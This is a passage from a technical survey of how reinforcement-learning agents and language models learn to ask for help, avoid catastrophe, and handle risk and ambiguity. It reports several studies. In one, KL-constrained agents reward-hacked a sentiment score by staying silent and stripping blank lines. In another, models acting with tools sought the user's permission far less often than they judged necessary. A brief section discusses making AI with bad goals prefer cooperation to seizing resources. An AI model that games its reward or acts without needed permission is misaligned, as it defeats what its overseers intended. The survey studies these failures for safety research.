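The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, local generalization would make each wrong action so mild that the agent would have at least a 61 percent chance of surviving even if it were always wrong. With fewer than 1,000 sections, the agent could ask for help in every one.

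### Acting in familiar situations and asking in others

A mentor whose behaviour has no pattern is an extreme case. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for ordinary methods to learn. A standard measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations in which policies from the class can give every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for rules of the form "turn down the gas above a certain temperature". In the impossibility proof, it equals the number of sections, which has no upper limit.

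A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations aren't too concentrated in small regions. If an adversary can choose them freely, the class must satisfy a stricter condition, a finite *Littlestone dimension*. The algorithm for two actions works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following. It draws one policy according to these weights and looks up the action it recommends.
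2. With a small fixed probability, the agent asks the mentor anyway and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. Otherwise, it finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took the recommended action. If this is too far away, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer.
4. If it is close enough, the agent takes the action without asking.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be, because the mentor must have taken the same action nearby. If *L* is 0.1 and the maximum distance is 0.001, 1,000 mistakes add at most 0.1 to the total chance of catastrophe.

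For a run of *T* steps in which *n* numbers describe each situation, the extra risk grows no faster than *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+1)</sup> and the number of questions no faster than *T*<sup>(4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)</sup>, apart from constants and logarithms. Without those factors, a million steps give these values:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question | Extra risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
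| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The guarantee is therefore weak for anything as complicated as a kitchen. If each situation is described by ten numbers, the run would have to last about 10<sup>42</sup> steps before the formula's upper limit fell to one question per ten steps. An agent might need far fewer questions than this if the situations it meets are mostly alike.

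### Worlds that never reset

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds an ordinary reward to maximize, because an agent can avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing. In the new setting, the agent's actions determine which situation comes next, some changes are permanent, and the world never resets.

The agent's loss is the difference between its total reward and what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same starting point. If the agent falls into a trap on the first step, every later step adds to its loss. This measure is stricter than asymptotic optimality, which does not penalize anything the agent does once it is in a trap.

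The agent needs no new algorithm for this. Its loss of reward is at most *T* + 1 times the catastrophe loss, where catastrophe loss now means the summed difference between the mentor's payoffs and the agent's. Because the agent never observes its payoffs, the guarantee holds for every payoff function that allows local generalization. We can therefore choose payoffs that measure how much each action pushes the agent towards situations the mentor would not have reached. If the total push is small, the agent visits nearly the same situations as the mentor and gets nearly as much reward per step.

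The number of questions now grows no faster than *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>, apart from the same factors. With ten numbers per situation and a million steps, this comes to questions on 53 percent of steps, down from 72 percent. Plaut and colleagues call the 2025 bounds "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded demonstrations at the start, so it doesn't have to explore the whole space by asking. The proof also assumes that the agent can measure distances between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

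### An adviser who is safe but not always right

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a guarantee for a Bayesian agent that can let an adviser take single actions in its place. The guarantee applies when the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses are finite. Each hypothesis describes both the world and how the adviser behaves in it.

The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state must take a best long-term action with at least some small probability ε. The post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* had introduced similar conditions, replacing an earlier requirement that the best action be the adviser's most likely choice. If every action is safe, even an adviser who acts at random meets both conditions. An agent that always delegated to such an adviser could do badly, so this agent has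 to learn to do better than its adviser.

The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling in which it keeps each sampled hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. It drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the adviser never does anything ruinous. Otherwise, the agent delegates.

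In the lever task, ordinary Thompson sampling was almost certain to pull a trapped lever eventually. Kosoy's agent would delegate to the adviser whenever it would otherwise pull a lever that might be a trap. Suppose the adviser pulls a good lever 10 percent of the time and never pulls a trap. If the adviser pulls the lever in question, the agent can rule out a trap. If the adviser hasn't pulled it in 22 delegations, the evidence favours a trap by about ten to one. The agent learns something from each delegation, so it doesn't need to delegate forever.

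If the agent plans about *H* steps ahead, its average loss per step shrinks like *H*<sup>−1/4</sup> and the number of delegations grows like *H*<sup>1/4</sup>. For a hundred million steps, these formulas give a loss of 0.01 and 100 delegations, far fewer than in the other model. But both bounds also contain a factor of about *N*<sup>1.5</sup>, where *N* is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, and the bound on the loss is too loose to be useful until *H* is above about 10<sup>12</sup>. The agent also depends on the true hypothesis being one of the *N*.

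### Keeping an optimizer close to an imitator

Developers of language models use a different method to keep an agent close to human behaviour. They first train a *base model* to imitate human text. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of this distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

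Here π(*a*) is the probability of action *a* under the new policy, and β(*a*) is its probability under the base model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If the base model never takes an action, any policy that sometimes takes it is infinitely far from the base model, which seems like strong protection.

Cohen and colleagues point out that the protection is much weaker if the base model only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose a trusted cook never leaves the gas on, but the imitator isn't sure of this and assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to leaving it on. A policy that leaves the gas on once in 1,000 times can match the imitator exactly, even though its KL divergence from the cook is infinite. Even a policy that leaves the gas on every time has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator.

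Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which always assigns some probability to the mentor behaving differently after an unprecedented event. The optimizer can wait for such an event and then adopt the different behaviour. This adds little KL divergence from the imitator if the event and the behaviour are simple to describe, and the increase occurs roughly once, however long the behaviour continues. "Get as much reward as possible" has a very short description, so a near-optimal policy can have a small KL divergence even if no human would follow it. More training data hardly helps, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet.

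Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified base model played the student. A separate program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent received this score as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation instead of a penalty. The team trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of those four because it earned much less reward than the others.

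The agents learned to say nothing, although they could also have earned reward by being kind teachers. The student often fell silent too, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The agents with a 20-nat budget also removed blank lines so that more replies fitted into the conversation. They used much of the budget on the first few silences, after which the base model itself assigned a high probability to further silence. In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching better than that of the 10-nat agents in 84.7 percent of cases, and better than that of the 20-nat agents in 88.7 percent.

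With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the base model would do with a probability of only 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you", so the agents had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model of them. Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't reduce the share of empty messages, so a small KL per token isn't reassuring. In the experiment, an optimizer exploited a simple behaviour to which the imitator still gave some probability, but this doesn't show that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple. The resulting behaviour was also rude rather than dangerous.

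### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The proposed remedy is an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda described in 2022. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the probability that is left over. With three plausible models of a cook, this might look as follows:

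| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stir | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Turn down the heat | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Leave the room | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.2 |

If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real cook does. Every policy is then at least as far from the imitator as it is from the cook, so a KL limit measured from the imitator also holds for the cook. If the cook never leaves the room, neither will any policy within the limit. The rule for choosing the set and its guarantee are the same as for the guardrail in the previous section.

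The imitator also asks for help less and less often. If we cube its probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over unlimited time, the total is finite. For example, if the total is 5, the probability can exceed 0.1 on at most 5,000 steps. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of it. Cohen and colleagues think a group of separately trained models might be a start, though they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the group may leave out the hypothesis that matters.

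### What the training tasks have to include

All of these agents have a built-in rule for asking for help. An agent whose caution comes only from its training tasks has to learn such a rule from them, so the tasks must include someone to ask.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, trained agents to master simple mazes, video games or simulated robot tasks without an expert, then tested them on unfamiliar versions in which they could hand control to one. They compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, in 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and handing over at random, with a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Policies that learned when to hand over by practising with the expert on the test tasks did substantially better in ten environments. Because this practice also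 exposed them to the test tasks, it's unclear how much practice in asking would help by itself.

The team also simulated asking for help without an outside expert. They made a weaker copy of the agent by training it on fewer tasks, and the fully trained agent acted as its expert. They used this setup only to choose between finished methods, but a designer could build training tasks the same way.

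The tasks also need a penalty for asking for help. In the lever example, asking the mentor was worthwhile over a wide range of priors when the penalty was 1, but not for any prior when it was 5. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives the general rule for a single decision. If the penalty for a mistake is *R* times the penalty for asking, the agent should ask whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − 1/*R*, which is 75 percent when *R* is 4. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the agent that does best on average will ask only if the penalty for a mistake is more than 10,000 times the penalty for asking. A designer who uses ordinary meta-training therefore has to account for rare disasters when setting the penalty for asking or choosing the mix of tasks.

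Language models have their own thresholds for asking for help, which nobody chose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict human decisions about loans, hotel bookings, films and online comments, and then either act on the prediction or pass the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to ask at an accuracy of about 53 percent, and the smaller GPT-5-nano only at about 91 percent. They then trained a model with nine billion weights to work out the expected loss in writing before deciding. It made the right choice in essentially every case, including on a kind of decision that was not in its training. But the prompt included the likely accuracy of its predictions. Without that information, the model made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84 percent.

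Reinforcement learning can teach a model to notice for itself when a task is missing information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed several necessary facts, or made them vague, in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about those facts. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent when given all the facts and 39 percent when it had to ask for them. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 86 and 5 percent. The team then trained a model with 32 billion weights, rewarding it for finding more of the missing or vague facts and penalizing it for irrelevant questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database tasks. None of these tasks involved danger, so it is unclear whether a model trained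 this way would also ask before a risky experiment.

An agent won't ask for help with something its network can't detect, whatever the penalty for asking. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right. In the test, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent could ask an expert when it was unsure of its next action. It usually ran past the coin and asked only when it reached the right-hand wall. Asking at random worked better, because the expert sometimes helped before the agent ran past the coin.

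To find out why, the team trained two helpers on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The helper that saw the screen had the agent ask on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper that saw only the agent's internal signals had it ask on 6.1 percent of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4 percent when it wasn't. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, since running right had always been enough. Plaut's algorithms assume an accurate measure of unfamiliarity, but this agent had no reason during training to notice where the coin was, which was the one thing that would change. It would have had a reason if the coin had been in different places across the training levels.

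Even a model that recognises when it should ask for permission may not ask while it is working. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten recent models short scenarios in which an assistant might delete files, send messages or buy things. The models first judged whether a proposed action needed the user's permission, and later carried out the same tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when it was acting, and one model's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. Three of the models followed a written policy almost perfectly when it settled the matter, so a general inability to follow rules doesn't explain the drop. A designer who wants to know whether training has taught an agent to ask therefore has to test it while it acts.

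## Changing the agent's experience to produce aversion to risk and ambiguity

A Bayes-optimal agent treats a guessed probability like a measured one. If its prior gives an untried lever a 30 percent chance of being a trap, it values a single pull just as it would if thousands of tests had shown that 30 percent of such levers are traps. Many people would be warier of the guess. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, tried to make agents similarly wary, mainly by changing their training experience.

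They follow the economist Frank Knight in distinguishing *risk*, where the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known, as with dice, from *ambiguity*, where the probabilities are unknown too. A risk-averse agent prefers a certain payoff to a variable one with the same average, and an ambiguity-averse agent prefers known probabilities to unknown ones.

### Four choices between boxes

Suppose you have to choose between two transparent boxes, each with ten marbles. Someone then draws a marble at random from your box. A green marble is worth 1, a red one -1 and a white one 0. Nobody has told you what a blue marble is worth.

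| Choice | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 green, 7 red | 7 green, 3 red |
| b | 10 white | 5 green, 5 red |
| c | known marbles that average 0 | 10 blue |
| d | known marbles that average 0 | 6 blue, 4 known |

An agent that maximizes its average payoff takes the right box in choice a and is indifferent in choice b. It needs a prior for the blue marbles to choose in c and d. If that prior gives −1, 0 and +1 equal chances, the blue marbles have an expected value of 0 and the agent is indifferent again.

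The risk-averse agent in this example values a box at its mean payoff plus β times the variance, where β is −1. In choice b, the mixed box has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the agent values it at −1 and takes the white marbles.

The ambiguity-averse agent has a set of priors instead of a single one. For each box, it calculates the average payoff under every prior and keeps the lowest. Under at least one prior, the agent loses 1 for each blue marble, so it avoids them.

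| Agent | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | right | indifferent | indifferent | indifferent |
| Risk-averse, with a prior | right | left | left | left |
| Ambiguity-averse | right | indifferent | left | left |

The last two agents differ only in choice b, where every probability is known. A test with only unfamiliar options therefore can't show which kind of aversion an agent has.

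### Ellsberg's argument

An experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 suggests that a designer couldn't get ambiguity aversion from ordinary meta-training by choosing a prior, however pessimistic. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives a version with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. You win $100 if the ball drawn has the colour you bet on. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with the known mix.

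Let *q* be the probability that a single prior gives to drawing red from the unknown urn. Someone who prefers the known urn when red wins must have a *q* below 0.5. If black wins instead, the chance of winning with the unknown urn is 1 − *q*, which is above 0.5, so the same person should switch to the unknown urn. But people stay with the known urn, so no value of *q* fits both choices.

Risk aversion doesn't explain the pattern either. If *q* is 0.5, both urns offer a one-half probability of winning $100, so an agent that considers only payoffs and their probabilities values them equally, however risk-averse it is.

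A set of priors does explain it. If *q* could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst case for the unknown urn is 0.4 whichever colour wins, while the known urn offers 0.5. The rule of choosing the option with the best worst case is called *maxmin expected utility*. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) lists it among several models that economists have proposed since Ellsberg.

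The priors in the set move closer together as evidence comes in. Suppose the expected share of red balls is one third under one prior and two thirds under another, and each prior carries as much weight as six earlier draws. After 94 further draws, half of them red, the two estimates are 0.49 and 0.51, and the agent has almost no reason left to avoid the urn. Grau-Moya and colleagues say that learning reduces ambiguity to risk in this way.

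Economists disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is rational. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet on red from the unknown urn for $45 and then, separately, a bet on black for $45. The agent's worst-case value for each bet is $40, so it refuses both, although together they would cost $90 and pay $100 for certain. An agent with a single prior would buy at least one of them. In favor of ambiguity aversion, it seems odd to act confidently on a made-up prior. If you are asked "are Cydophines also Abordites?" and have never heard either word, you have little reason to think the chance is 50 percent.

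Ellsberg's argument assumes that the contents of the urn don't depend on which colour wins, and a designer could break that assumption. The training program could pick the winning colour first and then fill the unknown urn so that, on average, only 40 percent of its balls have that colour. A Bayes-optimal agent trained on such urns would prefer the known urn whichever colour won. It would have learned that unknown urns are stacked against it, which is false if the urns it meets after training are fair. The designer would also have to stack every kind of unknown that the agent might meet later, and there is no obvious way to do this for unknowns that training leaves out.

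### Tilting the outcomes against the agent

For risk, Grau-Moya and colleagues do use an environment that works against the agent. After each action, the training program makes outcomes less likely if the agent values them highly and more likely if it values them little. If *T*(*o* | *a*) is the natural probability of outcome *o* after action *a*, and *V*(*o*) is the agent's current estimate of how good that outcome is, the training program uses

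$$\rho(o \mid a) \;\propto\; T(o \mid a)\; e^{\beta V(o)}$$

A negative β gives the agent worse luck than it should have, a positive β gives it better luck, and a β of 0 changes nothing.

If β is −1 for the box with five green and five red marbles, each green marble gets a weight of *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 0.37, and each red one a weight of *e*, or 2.72. The chance of drawing green falls from 0.5 to 0.12, and the average payoff from 0 to −0.76. The agent learns that this box loses money and comes to prefer white marbles, which the tilt can't affect because they all pay the same.

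The link to variance comes from looking at small values of β. When β is 0, the tilted average is the ordinary mean. As β moves away from 0, the average begins to change at a rate equal to the variance, because outcomes gain or lose weight in proportion to their distance from the mean. So, for small β, the agent learns a value of roughly the mean plus β times the variance:

| β | Chance of green | Average payoff in training | Mean + β × variance |
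|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.45 | −0.10 | −0.1 |
| −0.5 | 0.27 | −0.46 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0.12 | −0.76 | −1 |
| −2 | 0.02 | −0.96 | −2 |

At β = −1 the approximation is already rough, and at −2 it gives a value below the worst possible payoff. The values also differ from those of a standard risk-averse agent with exponential utility, which would value this box the same as a guaranteed −0.43 when β is −1. According to the paper's appendix, the two valuations differ, though they agree when β is zero or infinite.

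In longer tasks, the program draws ten possible next situations from the simulator and picks one, with probabilities weighted by exp(β*V*). A cruder version, which always picked the best or worst candidate, produced behaviour that was too extreme even with two candidates. Both versions require a simulator that can generate several continuations from the same moment, and access to the agent's value estimates during training.

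The tilt affects luck within a task but not the choice of task, which limits its use for safety. In the lever example, whether the new lever is a trap is fixed once the program draws the task. All ten continuations after pulling a trapped lever would be the same, so the tilt would have no effect and the agent would be as reckless as before. Oversampling bad tasks handles this case but, like CVaR over tasks, can miss a small risk that is present in every task.

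Tilting can even make an agent prefer a box whose contents it can't see. Suppose a closed box holds either all green or all red marbles, with equal chances. Either way, the tilt can't change the colour of the marble drawn, so the agent learns to value the box at 0. It values an open box of half green and half red marbles at −0.76, so it would rather bet on the closed one.

### Learning what to do when an ensemble disagrees

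For ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues add a way of detecting that something is new. They train an *ensemble*, a group of networks with different random starting weights, which tend to agree about familiar tasks and disagree about new ones. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Twenty networks learn separately to choose between boxes of white, green and red marbles.
2. The developers freeze these networks.
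3. A further network, the *top-level policy*, learns to choose between boxes that may also contain blue marbles. It sees only the mean and the standard deviation of the twenty networks' value estimates for each action, together with its own memory, its last action and the last reward.
4. The developers test the combined agent on yellow marbles, which no part of it has seen.

If blue marbles give a reward of -1 during the third step, the top-level policy learns that disagreement comes before a loss, and it should avoid yellow marbles too. If blue marbles give a high reward instead, it should seek out yellow ones. The paper compares this to someone who gets advice from a committee and learns from experience what usually happens when its members disagree.

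The top-level policy receives so little information because it might otherwise ignore the ensemble. If it could observe the marbles themselves, it could learn that blue ones are bad, which wouldn't help it with yellow ones. But hiding the situation also prevents the policy from responding differently to different kinds of novelty, and the paper leaves this problem unsolved.

Such an agent could also learn a fallback, like stopping, instead of planning for the worst. To teach it to call a mentor, a designer could add a "call" action in the third step and make it the best choice whenever the unfamiliar items appear.

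### Five experiments

The paper tests the tilt in two experiments and the ensemble in three:

| Task | Changed in training | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| One choice, contents visible | Outcomes tilted by β | At β = −1, agents mostly took the white box, and higher values of β made them take the mixed box more often |
| 20 choices, contents hidden | Outcomes tilted by β | Same pattern, stable after about eight choices |
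| One choice, contents visible | Blue marbles worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 | After bad blue marbles, agents avoided boxes with many yellow ones, and after good blue marbles they sought them out |
| 20 choices, contents hidden | Blue marbles worth various amounts | Same pattern, after a first choice that was always the single-colour box |
| Grid world with 20 marbles | Blue marbles worth −1 or 1 | After bad blue marbles, agents picked up fewer grey ones, which were new |

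In the four box experiments, the left box held marbles of a single colour, always white in the test, and the right box held a mixture. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested all 66 possible combinations of ten marbles in three colours. They trained five agents for each condition and showed each agent every combination in 100 different orders, for a total of 33,000 decisions per condition. With β at 0, the agents were not quite risk-neutral, possibly because of this kind of training's known tendency to overestimate values.

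When the contents were hidden, agents with β at 0 or below always tried the single-colour box first. This was also a sensible way to explore, because drawing one marble from that box shows what the rest of its marbles are worth.

The grid world had 64 squares, and the agent could see two squares in each direction. In each of 200 random layouts, it had 80 steps to collect green marbles and avoid red ones. The agent that had learned to avoid unfamiliar marbles also collected slightly fewer green ones, because it had to walk around both red and grey marbles. In this experiment, the top-level policy received all of the ensemble's value estimates, instead of only their mean and spread.

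The novelty in these tests is very easy to detect. The networks receive each colour as a separate input that is 1 when the colour is present and 0 otherwise. The input for yellow was always 0 in training, so the weights attached to it stayed at their random starting values. When a yellow marble appears, the networks' outputs will almost certainly differ. A real hazard may instead consist of familiar things in an unfamiliar arrangement, such as a cloth on a stove. The experiments also never switched the winning colour, so they show that the agents avoid new items but don't test for Ellsberg's pattern.

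### Caution without unfamiliar training items

*Learning to Be Cautious*, discussed in the section on pessimistic agents, also uses an ensemble to detect novelty, but its agents saw nothing unfamiliar in training. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks only on digits. An agent that planned for the worst of the networks' predictions still asked for help with most pictures of clothes or letters when it planned for each picture separately. It asked much less often when one policy had to cover all of them.

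The agent could find the help action because its reward never varied, so all the networks, from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic, learned the same prediction for it. The letters on which the agent didn't ask for help were mostly ones that look like digits, such as *o*, *s* and *l*. The networks agreed on these because they all mistook the letters for familiar digits, and planning for the worst can't help when every prediction is wrong in the same way.

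A second task had no help action. Answering with digit *a* earned a reward of *a* + 1 if correct and −(*a* + 2)/9 if wrong. When the agent can only guess, every answer has an average reward of −0.1, but a wrong "zero" gives −0.22 and a wrong "nine" gives −1.22. When shown pictures of clothes, the more robust policies chose lower numbers without being told that these were the cautious choices.

This caution led to false alarms when training data was limited. In a version with noisy rewards, the most robust policy asked for help on about 9 percent of ordinary digits after training on a tenth of the images, and on 2.5 percent after training on all of them.

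The three methods rely on the training tasks to different degrees:

| Method | Change to the training tasks | Added to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted outcomes | Luck depends on the agent's own value estimates | Nothing |
| Ensemble with a top-level policy | Unfamiliar items that pay badly | 20 networks and a policy that reads them |
| Worst-case planning over an ensemble | None | 2,000 networks and a planning algorithm |

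Only the tilt works through experience alone. Simply adding blue marbles to a single network's training mix would teach it only about blue marbles, because it cannot tell that yellow ones are new.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) applied worst-case planning to a simulated robot that waters plants in a room. The robot received a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for overwatering a plant or watering a cactus, but it could see these rewards in only half of the room. When all the cacti were in the other half, a robot with one reward network watered them about as often as ordinary plants, although the cacti looked different.

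In the next test, the robot could learn about both plants and cacti in the half with visible rewards, and the other half also contained new kinds of plant. With one reward network, the robot watered one new kind about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the half with visible rewards. The numerical code for this kind happened to be the exact opposite of the code for a cactus, so the network apparently treated it as a "super-plant". Planning for the worst case among ten networks, drawn from an ensemble of 500, reduced this to about 0.8 times per episode and led the robot to water ordinary plants 16 to 29 percent more often.

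Nearly all of this reduction comes from one kind of plant. The robot rarely watered two of the other new kinds with either method, and never watered the remaining two. The figure of four per episode also varied widely between the 30 runs. Planning for the worst of ten networks instead of the average of the worst five made little difference. The robot was more restrained with the new plants, but we can't say that it treated them better, because they had no correct treatment.

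### When the ensemble agrees and is still uncertain

A group of networks can also agree because they have all learned the same uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this for predictors trained on many tasks. Suppose a hidden coin decides whether the answer to a question is "yes" 90 percent of the time or 10 percent of the time, and nothing the network sees depends on the coin. The best prediction is 50 percent, and with enough training every network gives it. The networks then agree perfectly, even though learning how the coin landed would move the prediction to 90 or 10 percent. In an experiment with eight networks, the standard measure of disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the uncertainty it was supposed to measure stayed at 0.368.

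The same would happen with the lever. Twenty well-trained agents that had met traps in 30 percent of their tasks would all value trying a new lever at 14, so a top-level policy that read their estimates would find no disagreement. This fits the definitions above, because the agents have learned the probability of a trap and therefore face risk rather than ambiguity. Disagreement in an ensemble can thus reveal only things that were missing from its training. For hazards included in training, caution still has to come from the prior or the penalty. A designer also has to keep the unfamiliar items out of the ensemble's training, because the networks would otherwise learn to give them similar estimates.

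When training doesn't determine what the networks in an ensemble should predict, how much they disagree depends on an arbitrary choice, the size of their random starting weights. Young shows that for simple linear models that fit their data perfectly, doubling this size quadruples the variance between their predictions for a new input. The top-level policy of Grau-Moya and colleagues has some protection against this, because it can learn from the blue marbles how much this particular ensemble disagrees about new things, but a planner that simply assumes the worst prediction is correct has no such protection.

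Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use disagreement to decide how far to trust imagined experience. Their method learns from recordings of simulated robots and represents each task as a list of numbers. It pushes these lists outwards from their average to invent tasks beyond the training range, and an ensemble predicts what would happen in them. If the ensemble's disagreement about an imagined step is *u*, that step counts towards training with a weight of

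$$\frac{1}{1 + \lambda u}$$

where λ sets the strength of the pessimism. When λ*u* is 4, the step counts one fifth as much as one on which the networks agree. On tasks outside the training range, the method earned more reward on average than five competitors in all eight families of tasks. This is a way to widen the task distribution without collecting more data, but it makes the robot more competent in new tasks and gives it no reason to avoid them. Jeong and colleagues also limit their claims to more extreme versions of familiar tasks, such as a goal that is further away, and exclude tasks of a different kind.

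Even within the training range, networks may handle uncertainty worst when it is greatest. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with an exact Bayesian predictor on artificial sequences. It uses "ambiguity" in a different sense, for situations in which many of the training tasks still fit the evidence. The transformers' errors were largest in these situations, shortly after the start of a sequence, and all four sizes of model had this problem. Training more on short sequences did not help significantly. An agent in a new kitchen is in the same position during its first few minutes, when it most needs to be careful.

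### Risk and ambiguity in language models

Language models already seem to avoid ambiguity, at least in the standard test. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered several models a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unknown mix. Most chose the known urn nearly every time, far more consistently than people do. However, Ellsberg's urns are a textbook example, so a model may pick the known urn because it has read about them, and it may not be equally wary of an unfamiliar command on someone's computer. The preference was also not very stable, since steering the internal signals of two of the models towards sadness weakened it.

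Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained language models to be risk-averse about money and other resources. The idea, which they take from Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, is that an AI system with bad goals would then prefer a small, reliable payment for cooperating to a gamble on seizing much more. Their target is exponential utility:

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

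where *x* is in dollars. An agent with this utility would value a coin flip for $100 at about $38, and a 75 percent chance of $600 at about $138. But it would value a coin flip for a billion dollars at only $69, because utility levels off so quickly. That is why such an agent should be cheap to pay off.

The team wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character and put it in the prompt of one copy of the model. A second copy, without the description, answered open-ended questions about decisions and learned to match the probabilities that the first copy gave to each word of these answers. The 960 questions covered subjects from personal finance to research budgets, but none had the format of the main test, a menu of gambles with stated probabilities.

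The team then changed the test, for instance by hiding the decision in a longer document or replacing the numbers with words such as "likely". The best versions of two Qwen models still made the target choice 90 and 95 percent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the menus. For two Gemma models, training on the menus worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down every gamble that was only slightly better than the safe option. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards to later ones, an unintended effect.

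## Training agents to explore new tasks safely

Most of the agents described so far treat harm as lost reward, so their designers have to choose how large the penalty is. If it is too small, the agent does damage whenever that increases its total reward, and if it is too large, the agent may learn to do nothing. The alternative is to count harm separately. After each action the agent receives a reward and also a *cost*, for example 1 for every plate it breaks. The user sets a *cost budget*, which limits the total cost of an episode. Researchers call such a task a *constrained Markov decision process*.

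In ordinary safe reinforcement learning, an agent trains on one task until it keeps to the limit and then works on that same task. An agent that learns in context does its learning in a task it has never seen, so it has to respect the budget from the first episode, when it knows least. If *G<sub>k</sub>* is the reward in episode *k*, *C<sub>k</sub>* the cost and δ the budget, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le \delta \;\text{ for every } k$$

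The limit applies to the average harm per episode. Suppose a kitchen robot can take a short route that earns a reward of 10 and breaks four plates, or a long one that earns 6 and breaks none. If the limit is one broken plate per episode, the best policy takes the short route a quarter of the time. It earns 7 on average and stays within the limit, but it still breaks four plates in one episode out of four. A limit on the average therefore suits small, repeated harms better than disasters.

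A budget still implies a penalty per plate. When that penalty is 1, the short route is worth 10 − 4 = 6, the same as the long one, so mixing the two can be optimal. The user chooses the budget, and training searches for the penalty that enforces it.

### Two early systems

Rats avoid the smell of carnivores' urine without having to learn that it means danger. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, gave an agent something similar. Its policy network learned each new task by reinforcement learning, while a second *instinct network* stayed fixed and adjusted every action:

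$$\text{action} = s \times \text{policy's action} + (1-s) \times \text{instinct's action}$$

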